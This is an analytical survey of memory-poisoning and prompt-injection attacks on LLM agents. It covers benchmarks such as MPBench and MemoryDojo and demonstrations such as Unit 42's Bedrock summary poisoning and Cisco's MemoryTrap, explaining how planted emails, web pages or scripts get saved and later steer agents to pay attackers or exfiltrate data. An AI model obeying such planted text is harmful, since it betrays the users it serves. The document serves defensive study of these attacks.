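Excessive agency rose from sixth to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh, but this doesn't show that either problem has become more frequent. A ranking gives only the order of entries, not the distances between them, and an entry can rise because others fall.

OWASP also changed its method, combining its experts' votes with incident data for the first time. Invicti says the data came from public vulnerability databases. Misinformation ranked far higher in that data than in the vote, so its rise may be due more to the new method than to any change in how language models behave.

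Project leaders told ReversingLabs that the vote carries three-quarters of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' collective judgement. They said the remaining quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when perception and evidence differ widely.

These weights don't by themselves explain the order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but OWASP says that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone, so its incident rank was eleventh at best. Its average would then be at least

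$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti calls it the one entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If that means it came second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it ahead of prompt injection. But prompt injection finished first, so OWASP must have combined the results another way, perhaps by using scores instead of ranks.

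Accounts also differ on where the vote and the data agree best. In the project's announcement, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says they agree best on excessive agency. His company sells protection against misbehaving agents. It also helped to write ATLAS's entries on them and supports the OWASP list, so agreement between the two catalogues doesn't independently confirm that their priorities are right.

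OWASP has an explanation for the low number of prompt injection incidents. According to the passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates a risk that companies are already paying to contain. This could well be true, but the count can't confirm it. The number of recorded incidents, $N$, depends on at least three things:

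$$N = A \times s \times r$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempted attacks, $s$ is the share that succeed, and $r$ is the share of successful attacks that the database records under the right heading. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts, 0.1% succeed, and a tenth of the successes are recorded this way. The database would then show ten incidents. It would also show ten if attackers made only 200 attempts and half succeeded, with the same rate of recording. The same count can therefore result from strong defences facing many attacks or weak defences facing few.

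OWASP's explanation relies mainly on a low $s$, but a low $r$ is at least as plausible. Public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many people use, such as Copilot. A small company whose own assistant pays a thief will probably report invoice fraud, if it reports anything, and may never learn that an email misled the assistant.

How OWASP classified incidents could lower $r$ further. EchoLeak, for example, began with a prompt injection and leaked sensitive information. It also depended on a program automatically loading a link in the answer, which the 2026 list covers under improper output handling. If OWASP gave each incident only one label, it must have put some prompt injections in other categories.

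The vote has weaknesses too, since people who work on prompt injection are likely to think it important. Controlled tests, where researchers know how many attacks they tried, provide a better argument for putting it first. *INFUSE*, for instance, found that nearly a fifth of attacked runs were compromised. These tests can estimate $s$ for particular agents and attacks, but not $A$. Measuring how common prompt injection is would require companies to publish how many attempts they detect, including the ones that fail.

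## How planted text gets into an agent's memory

Memory poisoning, which ATLAS and OWASP both list, requires one more step than one-off prompt injection, because the agent or another program has to save the planted text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents come to save it. The paper assumes an attacker who can't open the memory, change the system prompt or write messages as the user, and can only leave text where the agent will read it during ordinary work.

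### Three kinds of memory

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory by what it records.

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference, a company policy or a supplier's account number.
- Experience memory holds past tasks and how they turned out, so that the agent can repeat what worked and avoid what failed.
- Procedural memory holds instructions for a kind of task. When a matching task comes up, the agent loads them and follows the steps.

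They consider procedural memory the most serious target because it directly controls what the agent does, while the other two kinds only inform its reasoning. In practice, the difference can be small. If the invoice assistant has the thief's account number in its factual memory, it can pay the thief even if nobody has tampered with its procedural memory.

### Four routes into memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe a write to memory like this:

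$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory before the write and $\mathcal{M}'$ is the memory after it. $U$ is the user's request and any documents that come with it, and $W$ selects what to save. An outsider who wrote one of the documents controls only part of $U$, so the attack depends on how $W$ works. Dash and colleagues identify four routes, which differ in what triggers the write and who decides its content.

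The simplest way for text to enter an agent's memory is an explicit request. The user tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as told, without judging whether it is worth keeping. This is fine as long as only the user can make such requests. But if the model mistakes a line in an email for a request from the user, the sender decides what the agent remembers.

Under a standing policy, the system prompt tells the agent to save anything that seems relevant or useful. Any text the agent reads can then trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy. The thief doesn't have to ask the invoice assistant to save a supplier's new bank details, because they already seem relevant and useful.

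When the context fills up or a session ends, the agent's software may also have a model summarise the conversation and save the summary to memory. The summarising prompt and the model determine what the summary contains. An outsider can influence both when a summary is written and what it says, because a long document can push the context past its limit and a model may take a repeated claim to be important. A summary can also lose the source of a claim, so that planted text such as the thief's notice enters memory as plain fact.

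Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The trigger is something about how the task went, such as a new sequence of steps, recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simple success. The agent decides whether the steps are worth keeping. Suppose the invoice assistant pays the thief, receives the bank's confirmation and saves the steps as its procedure for paying that supplier. The confirmation is genuine, so the procedure appears to work. Some agents also revise their procedures after using them, and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. Each further payment to the thief would then make the procedure look more reliable. (If the user asks for the procedure, Dash and colleagues count it as an explicit request, because the user triggered the write.)

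An explicit request to save something is called a direct write. The other three kinds are called inferred writes because the model works out what to save. Although the model formally makes that decision, it chooses from text that other people wrote, so a stranger who can guess what it looks for can supply text that fits.

### Orders and ordinary facts

Dash and colleagues found nine weaknesses that make these routes exploitable. Two are in the models, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. The table shows how their six classes of attack use these weaknesses.

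| Attack class | What the attacker plants | Route | Weaknesses it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An order to save something | Explicit request | The model confuses instructions with data; all sources share one context; nothing checks an entry before storage |
| Conditional command insertion | An order to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | Explicit request | The model confuses instructions with data; all sources share one context; nothing checks an entry before storage |
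| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated in several places | Summary | The model loses track of sources; the summarising prompt doesn't separate trusted from untrusted text; outside text can trigger the summary |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact that reads like ordinary information | Standing policy | The model loses track of sources; the policy is vague; nothing checks an entry before storage |
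| False precedent insertion | A record of a successful task that never happened | Standing policy | The model loses track of sources; the policy is vague; nothing checks an entry before storage |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step in a task that the agent turns into a procedure | Finished task | Nothing checks a new procedure; later revisions build on the harmful step |

Dash and colleagues call the two kinds of command and the repeated claim "strong-signal" attacks, because their text contains patterns that a program could detect. They call the false fact, the false precedent and the harmful step "weak-signal" attacks, because these read like legitimate content. The thief's notice would be a weak-signal attack, since nothing in its wording marks it as an attack. The detectors they tested missed more of the weak-signal attacks than the strong-signal ones.

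Strong and weak signals don't correspond exactly to orders and facts. A repeated claim, for example, is a strong signal even though it contains no order. When a planted order succeeds, the agent may save only a plain statement, such as a supposed user preference. Someone who inspects the memory later would then see the statement but not the order that put it there.

Torres and colleagues, whose changed-email-address attack was described earlier, compared blunt instructions with milder wording (false facts and polite requests). The milder wording was much less effective at making agents exceed limits the user had set, such as a rule against sending email without review. The researchers suggest that agents treated it as optional guidance. But when the aim was to leak sensitive information, blunt instructions were relatively weak, and the milder wording worked about as well as it did for most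 other aims. Avoiding anything that looks like an order therefore doesn't always make an attack less effective.

### What MPBench measured

To measure how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench. It has 3,240 cases, with 600 for each attack class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. The tasks involve tools such as email, calendars, files and web browsing. The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, both running on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default prompts and memory settings.

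In each case, the agent works on a task whose material includes the planted text. A judge model then checks whether the agent's memory contains what the attacker wanted to plant. In a later session, the user asks about a related subject, and the judge model checks whether the planted entry affected the agent's response.

The paper's "attack success rate" counts only the writing step. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of successfully written cases in which the entry later affects a response. Multiplying the two gives the rate for the whole attack:

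$$P(\text{written and influential}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{influential} \mid \text{written})$$

On average across the attack classes, OpenClaw saved the planted content 34.25% of the time and HERMES 66.67%. Once saved, the content influenced OpenClaw 17.40% of the time and HERMES 64.70%.

For policy-conformant facts, the class closest to the thief's email, the calculation for OpenClaw is

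$$0.0833 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.005$$

and for HERMES it is

$$0.6450 \times 0.4212 \approx 0.27$$

The same kind of false fact succeeded in about 1 in 200 attempts on one agent and more than 1 in 4 on the other. The table gives rounded figures for every class. "Both" is the product of the two rates.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Influential if written | Both | HERMES: written | Influential if written | Both |
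|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Ordinary-looking fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% | 36% |

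A test that measured only whether an agent saves planted text to memory could be quite misleading. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two kinds of attack were nearly equally successful overall because the conditional commands rarely had any effect later.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between the agents to their design. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it starts condensing its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold planted text can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. An agent that saves and recalls freely is more useful on long projects, but the researchers conclude that it is also easier to poison.

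This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the agents differ in many ways and nobody ran HERMES with OpenClaw's saving policy to see how much the gap would shrink. Automatic loading can't be the full explanation either. False facts and false precedents were in the context of every later HERMES session but changed the response less than half the time, perhaps because the model ignored them or they weren't relevant to the user's question.

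On OpenClaw, orders worked better than facts on average, but OpenClaw saved false precedents more often than explicit commands. HERMES saved explicit commands least often of all six classes. Perhaps model makers have trained hardest against plain commands in outside text, since that is the best-known form of prompt injection.

MPBench has other limits. In the email, Slack and web browsing cases, the planted text arrived in a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real mail tool might give no such warning, so deployed agents could do worse. A language model wrote the variable parts of the test cases, and the researchers only spot-checked them. The later question always concerned the subject of the poisoned entry, so the influence rates don't apply to the many later sessions that would have nothing to do with it.

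### What the attacker needs

Earlier research assumed attackers had much more power than Dash and colleagues allow. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the attacker could add records directly to an agent's memory or document collection. The attack also needed a later request to contain a particular phrase, called a trigger. The trigger caused the software to retrieve the planted records, and the agent then imitated the harmful action they described. Without the trigger, the agent behaved almost normally.

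The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and one that worked with health records. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of each store. The software retrieved them 82% of the time, and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. (The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure better.)

An attacker can realistically add records if the agent draws on a source anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. This is much less realistic for a company's private assistant. The attacker also has to get the trigger into someone else's request.

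*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The agent saves past questions along with its reasoning and uses them as examples when a similar question comes up.

In the medical version, the attacker's questions include a false claim that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent reasons from the claim and saves the result. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves its earlier reasoning and looks up the second patient instead. A doctor or patient could then rely on the wrong prescription. On average, 98.2% of attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and the attack produced the intended reasoning 76.8% of the time.

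MINJA still depends on a shared memory, and its results may depend on how much that memory already contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the medical attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. With six genuine entries already in place, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero.

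This test used only one pair of patients and one target question. The software also compared questions by spelling instead of meaning, and retrieved at most three entries, so two genuine questions about the patient could easily displace a planted one. Still, a hospital's memory would contain many genuine entries, so an attack that works on an empty memory may fail there.

A full memory doesn't stop every attack, though. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started each agent with 2,000 genuine entries and usually planted only one. They examined another assumption of earlier work, that agents store text more or less as it arrives. Many newer memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them, which can remove a trigger or separate it from the false claim.

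Mem0 is a memory system that extracts and rewrites information before storing it. In tests on a personal assistant, using Mem0 instead of plain storage cut AgentPoison's success rate from 72% to 2% and MINJA's from 45% to 3%. Neither attack was designed for this processing. MemPoison, which plants a statement designed to survive the rewriting, succeeded 95% of the time with Mem0.

Wang and colleagues say an attacker could deliver the text through a web page, document or email. In their experiments, however, the text entered through chat, and the later question had to contain the trigger. MemPoison therefore shows that planted text can survive selective storage, but it doesn't test an attack by someone who can only send an email.

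Torres and colleagues tested whether an attacker could plant false memories using only emails and calendar invitations. The attacker couldn't query the agent and needed no trigger, because an ordinary request to email a colleague could make the agent recall a false address. They gave each agent memories of a simulated working week, then tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models. About 98% of the planted messages got into memory. The average activation rate, meaning how often a planted memory steered what the agent did, was about 60%.

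The 98% figure mainly measures what happens when a memory system has no rules about which sources to trust. Most of the systems stored every incoming message in some form, so the attacker didn't have to find a way to get text saved. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, sometimes lost the planted part. ExpeL also had the lowest activation rates, apparently because it treats memories as examples of past attempts instead of established facts.

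### How much the model matters

MPBench's use of a single model is a serious limitation, because other models have given very different results. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) planted commands in text, PDFs and images that users then asked an agent about. OpenClaw saved the commands in 73.7% of cases and Claude Code in 66.9%. The models were Qwen3-Max and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the Claude Code figure is weak evidence of how the product behaves with Anthropic's own models, which most people use with it.

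The document's format also affected how many commands OpenClaw saved. It saved 99.4% of those in plain text, 67.2% of those in PDFs and 54.5% of those in images. The researchers suggest that reading a PDF or image usually takes an extra tool call, which makes the agent more likely to treat the content as coming from outside.

Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about the user in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 across the 200 cases aimed at agents' actions. The planted text came from an automated search for wording that worked, so a determined attacker could match the rate for GPT-5.5, but a careless one would probably do worse.

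Wang and colleagues tested the same agent, HERMES, with different models. Through its chat interface, they told HERMES that a harmful medical recommendation was the user's preference. Four models saved it every time, GPT-5.4 saved it 83% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 saved it only 20% of the time. But in another experiment, separate memory software decided what to save, and Claude only answered questions using the saved entries. The planted entry got into memory 92% of the time, and the overall attack succeeded 88% of the time.

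Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help more when a model decides what to save than when it answers from memory. The experiments differed in other ways, so this conclusion needs a more direct test. If it is right, a company that picks a cautious model for its assistant may get little protection when another component writes the assistant's memories.

### A poisoned summary in Amazon Bedrock

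*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that planted text can enter an agent's memory through session summaries. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for creating agents. When memory is turned on, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

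In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page also contained hidden text that imitated the markup separating the conversation from the summarising model's instructions. The model therefore treated the attacker's words as part of its instructions and put them in the summary. The assistant's answer about the parks looked normal because the hidden text was aimed at the summary.

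A few days later the user returned to book a trip. The assistant made the booking correctly, but it also used its web-reading tool to send the details to the attacker's server. Unlike MINJA, this attack worked even though each user had a separate memory, but the attacker had to persuade the user to give the assistant the link.

The researchers used Amazon's default prompts but left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks is an effective remedy. Unit 42 accepts that the built-in protections can stop this attack, and says the problem is prompt injection in general rather than a vulnerability in Bedrock. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work or how many customers leave the filter off.

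### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

MemoryTrap, the flaw Cisco found in Claude Code, worked differently. Claude Code keeps notes about the user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt.

In Cisco's demonstration, the user asked Claude Code to set up a software project and agreed when the agent offered to install the packages the project needed. The installation ran a script, which is a normal feature of the package manager, npm. The script overwrote the memory files for all the user's projects and changed settings so that the agent would keep loading them. When the user later asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it directly in the source code and gave no security warning.

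The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes this as persistent prompt injection, which fits the effect, but the text didn't enter by any of Dash and colleagues' four routes. A program running with the user's permissions edited the files. The agent never decided to save the text, so a model that refused to save anything from a stranger would have been just as exposed. The attacker had direct access to memory, as in AgentPoison, but got it through an ordinary software package.

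Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets users, and scripts running as the user, change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is reasonable for the script itself, which could have done plenty of other damage with the same permissions. It is less satisfying for the memory files, because a user who later removes the package may not think to check what the agent remembers. In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. A malicious script can still write text to the memory files, but the model should give that text less authority.

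## How poisoned memories are recalled and spread

A false entry in an agent's memory has an effect only if the agent later uses it. Suppose the invoice assistant has saved the thief's account number. The thief gets next month's payment only if the memory software keeps the number when it tidies its entries and retrieves it when the bookkeeper asks for payments, and the assistant then uses it. The attack can fail at any of these steps, so memory systems that are equally easy to poison may differ greatly in how often the attack succeeds.

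### What rewriting does to a planted claim

Rewriting a memory can remove a planted claim or make it more convincing. The benchmark in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) classifies claims from sources without authority by whether rewriting removes them, keeps their source or uncertainty attached, or restates them as plain facts, user preferences or standing rules.

How often a claim loses its qualifications seems to depend on the kind of text it comes from. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports that, in earlier work by Kwon, 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost their qualifications, compared with 7% of entries drawn from business email. The lower rate for email is mildly reassuring for an assistant that mostly reads a company's mailbox.

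Keeping a record of each memory's source may not help much, though. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents responded to how confidently a memory was worded and not to where it came from. Claims had the same effect whether they had a named source, no source or a forged authority, so an attacker can word a planted memory confidently from the start. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that routine tidying, by cutting old text, summarising it and ranking it for retrieval, did not reliably remove planted instructions.

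### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways for planted text to reach a later task. In persistence, the software retrieves the entry it originally saved. In propagation, later writes carry the planted text into other entries, and the software retrieves one of those. For example, if the invoice assistant retrieves the thief's account number, pays the invoice and saves a record of the payment, that record also contains the number and remains after someone deletes the original note.

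*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) showed that a mistake can spread through memory without any attacker. The researchers gave agents a memory that held a revoked company rule and the stricter rule that replaced it. When an agent followed the revoked rule, they saved its decision as a new entry and gave related tasks to new agents. In an earlier test, a filter that hid revoked rules had cut such mistakes to zero. With the saved decision in memory, agents using the same filter made the mistake in 72% to 83% of runs. Nobody had revoked the decision, so the filter did not hide it.

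Those figures come from a version of the test that forced every decision into memory. When the researchers used the memory system's normal process instead, it kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The mistake then occurred in 8% to 13% of runs. How far the mistake spreads therefore depends heavily on how much the software saves about the agent's own decisions. An application designed to log those decisions to memory is closer to the forced version.

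### How MemoryDojo follows planted text

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tracks one piece of planted text through many later tasks. It has 155 task sequences in four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long harmless history. The longest sequence has 60 tasks.

Each task was a separate session with a fresh context, so planted text could influence later tasks only through memory. In each run, the researchers planted text in one tool result, normally in the first session, and did not intervene again. In banking, the attacker's goal was a $10 transfer to a particular account; in travel, a recommendation for a particular hotel; and in the other domains, a message to a chosen recipient.

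The benchmark reports several rates, which are easy to confuse.

- The **insertion rate** is the share of runs in which the memory contains some version of the planted text after the session where it arrived. An exact copy, a rewritten version and a recognisable fragment all count.
- The **recall rate** is the share of all later tasks for which the software retrieves at least one entry containing the planted text.
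- The **action rate** is the share of all later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Recommending the hotel counts as an action here.
- The **run rate** is the share of runs in which the agent does so at least once after the session where the text arrived.

The researchers tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. These results are for sequences within one domain and planted text that they had not tuned to the memory system.

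| Memory system | Insertion rate | Recall rate | Acted on, when recalled | Action rate | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Take Graphiti. Its software recalled the planted text in 33.43% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.21% of those, so the action rate is

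$$0.3343 \times 0.2321 \approx 0.0776$$

or 7.76%. The 93 sequences contain 802 tasks, of which 709 come after the first session. In one pass through them, these rates correspond to about 237 tasks with the planted text in view and 55 in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The insertion rate doesn't enter the calculation separately, because the recall rate already counts the tasks in runs where nothing was stored.

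The run rate can rank systems differently from the action rate. Letta's action rate is about twice Graphiti's, but fewer of its runs were affected. When an attack on Letta worked, it evidently worked in task after task, while on Graphiti it succeeded occasionally in more of the runs. A bank that can't tolerate even one false transfer should care more about the run rate. (The action rate also gives more weight to long sequences, since it pools all the later tasks.)

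### Why similar storage led to different results

Four of the systems stored the planted text almost every time, and the agent acted on it in just under a quarter of the tasks where it appeared. Their action rates therefore differ almost entirely because of recall, which depends on what each system searches and returns.

A-MEM keeps a note on each session and searches those notes, so a search can return much of the original text. Memora extracts short facts but links them to the sessions they came from. A search that finds a harmless fact can follow the link and return the whole session, including the planted text. Graphiti also stores whole sessions, but its searches return only short statements about how things are related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored session contained the planted text word for word, but the retrieved statements did not include it.

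Letta has a "core memory" that it shows to the agent in every session, whatever the task. Planted text stored there doesn't have to match the user's request to be recalled, which may be why successful attacks on Letta were so persistent. Mem0, by contrast, saves only the facts it extracts, and in about four in ten runs no trace of the planted text remained.

The experiment compared complete products, each with its own settings. For example, Mem0 could return 20 facts per search, and A-MEM only five notes. The results don't show how much of the gap would remain if every system retrieved the same amount of text.

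The memory systems usually recalled planted text from its original entries alone (persistence), and less often from newer entries it had spread to (propagation). When Graphiti recalled the planted text, it retrieved only the original entries 82% of the time, only newer entries 5% of the time, and both 13% of the time. On A-MEM, which revises old notes as new ones arrive, the shares were 60%, 8% and 32%. MemoryDojo may understate propagation in some real products because it leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it saves. Planted text could therefore spread only if the agent repeated it in its actions and answers, or if the memory software worked it into other entries.

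Planted text worked better on all five memory systems when the researchers optimised it for each one. The action rate rose only from 7.8% to 9.3% on Graphiti, but from 15.3% to 46.3% on Letta. Letta's recall rate rose by just seven percentage points, so most of the gain came from the agent acting more often on what it recalled. Whether an agent acts on recalled text also depends on the model. On Graphiti, GPT-5.4-mini had the same optimised text in its context in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%.

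### Unrelated tasks, later sessions and fuller memories

In the sequences that mixed domains, agents rarely acted on planted text unrelated to the current task. For example, an agent is apparently less likely to follow a planted instruction to transfer money when the user wants to compare rental cars. A-MEM recalled the planted text in 82% of tasks in the attacker's chosen domain and a somewhat lower 66% of tasks in other domains, but the share of tasks in which the agent acted on it fell from 27% to 5%. Memora showed the same pattern. On Graphiti, the agent never pursued the attacker's goal outside the chosen domain.

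The effect also weakened over time on four of the systems, whose action rates were higher in the first ten tasks after the planted text arrived than beyond the thirtieth. Letta's action rate stayed at about 15%, and Letta kept recalling the text in more than half of tasks.

The researchers then repeated the mixed sequences with a memory that already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The table gives each rate without and with that history. (These figures shouldn't be set beside the earlier table, because only about a quarter of the tasks here fall in the attacker's domain.)

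| Memory system | Recall rate | Action rate | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

Insertion rates barely changed, so the history helped mainly by making the planted text compete with more entries at retrieval. Sunil and colleagues likewise found that a few genuine entries greatly weakened an attack on a medical agent. An average action rate can understate the risk. Memora's was 5.3%, but the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of runs.

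Letta had the highest action rate when its memory started empty, but a rate of zero when the memory already held some history. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so the planted text was seldom stored there permanently. A company that tested memory systems only with empty memories could therefore have ranked Letta last, although it would have come first in tests with some history.

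Memory systems that recall less planted text may also be less useful for answering questions about harmless history. After each of these runs, the agent answered one such question. It was correct most often with A-MEM (77%) and Memora (75%), the two systems that recalled the most planted text. It was correct 70% of the time with Graphiti and about 65% with Letta and Mem0. Five systems are too few to establish a trade-off, but software that recalls more of the past would probably recall more planted text too.

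### Files that load in every session

When an agent loads a memory file into every session, text planted in that file enters the context without having to be selected over other text. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Nanobot, an agent of this kind. In 36 of their attacks, the planted text had to get into the memory file and then affect five later sessions.

GPT-5.4 saved the text in only three of the 36 cases, but acted on all three in every later session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in eight and acted on six to eight of them in each session, and Qwen3-235B saved it in 24 and acted on 14 to 17. The number of cases acted on did not fall steadily across sessions for any of the models.

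This is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because there was little to change the results between sessions. Each of the five sessions began afresh with the same request and an unchanged file, with no other work in between. The test does show that the models rarely questioned their own memory file. GLM-5 acted on the planted text less reliably than the others, in four of the nine cases where it had saved the text, but the logs show that it never questioned the memory itself. It sometimes asked the user to confirm before sending data to an address that looked external.

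Xu and colleagues also tested a file of scheduled tasks, which the agent wakes at set intervals to carry out. Text planted in this file takes effect without any request from the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the planted text in 18 of 30 cases and acted on it in 15 to 17 of those 18 at each of the five wake-ups.

### Entries that do harm only in combination

Checking each new entry separately can miss an attack spread over several. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. In 253 of its 1,227 cases, the attacker plants several entries at different times. Each is plausible alone, but an agent that recalls them together draws a false or harmful conclusion. In another 621 cases, a single entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, much as Pulipaka and colleagues' planted memories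 had no effect until a conversation made them relevant.

Across ten models, the combined entries produced the attacker's intended result 51.73% of the time without a defence. Checking each entry for consistency before saving it reduced this to 22.54%. The same check reduced the success rate from 45.37% to 4.77% for attacks that used one openly harmful entry, and from 76.72% to 27.80% for attacks that used dormant entries. The check judges each entry when it arrives, but the harm in a combined attack doesn't exist until later.

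To confirm that the combination was responsible, the researchers removed entries from what the agent recalled and measured how far its answer changed. For two entries $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change from removing entry $i$, $\Delta_j$ the change from removing $j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change from removing both. Suppose a complete change counts as 1 and the false answer needs both entries. Removing either one, or both, then restores the right answer, so $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If entry $i$ did all the harm, the result would be $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The measured average for combined attacks was 0.176. The entries did interact, then, though less cleanly than in the ideal case.

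An attack that depends on several entries also has more ways to fail. The software retrieved only three entries per request, so planted entries had to fill most of those places. With defences at the writing stage, 39% of combined attacks got into memory but failed because the software didn't retrieve all the entries they needed. A defence that favoured reliable sources at retrieval barely affected single harmful entries but cut the success rate of combined attacks to 17%, presumably because losing one entry was enough to make them fail.

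The 51.73% figure probably overstates how well such attacks work in general, because reviewers repaired or discarded the many candidate cases whose pieces didn't produce the intended result together. The comparison between defences is more informative than the rate.

### Memories that users and agents share

When several people use an agent with a shared memory, a poisoned entry can affect someone who never encountered the planted text, as in Dong and colleagues' attack on a medical agent. One user's saved entry can also mislead another without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. Another user, who means the calendar year, later asks the same question and gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

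In the tests, one user's harmless convention changed another user's result 57% to 71% of the time, depending on the data. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if reused and paired them with related tasks, so ordinary users would see far fewer errors. Rewriting each interaction to remove such conventions before saving it cut the rate from 57% to 6% for Slack conversations, but only from 71% to 33% for one set of medical records. The medical agent's memories included program code, which could still apply the old convention after the rewriting had removed the explanation.

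Agents that share a memory can also repeat one another's mistakes. Shen and colleagues gave three agents the memory with the revoked rule. One carried out a task, a second (the reviewer) independently said what the policy required, and a third planned the next request. When the first agent followed the revoked rule and saved its decision, the reviewer made the same mistake 96.3% of the time. When the first agent saved nothing, the reviewer still made the mistake 81.7% of the time.

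The saved decision thus accounts for about 15 percentage points. The rest could occur without the agents influencing each other, because they used the same model and read the same outdated rule. A second agent that checks the invoice assistant's payments would add little protection if it looked up the supplier's account number in the same poisoned memory.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents on four models and then asked a separate agent questions that it could answer only from the team's memory. If the memory held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, that agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. When the memory also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though it often gave both. With three or more false claims against one true one,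 it gave only the false answer in 42% of cases.

Repetition could do damage if it filled an agent's memory with copies of a false claim. Software that discards duplicates only partly prevents this, because it can miss reworded copies. One rule that required two independent sources before saving a claim blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim. When the copies were reworded, enough got through that the questioned agent repeated the false claim in 68% of cases.

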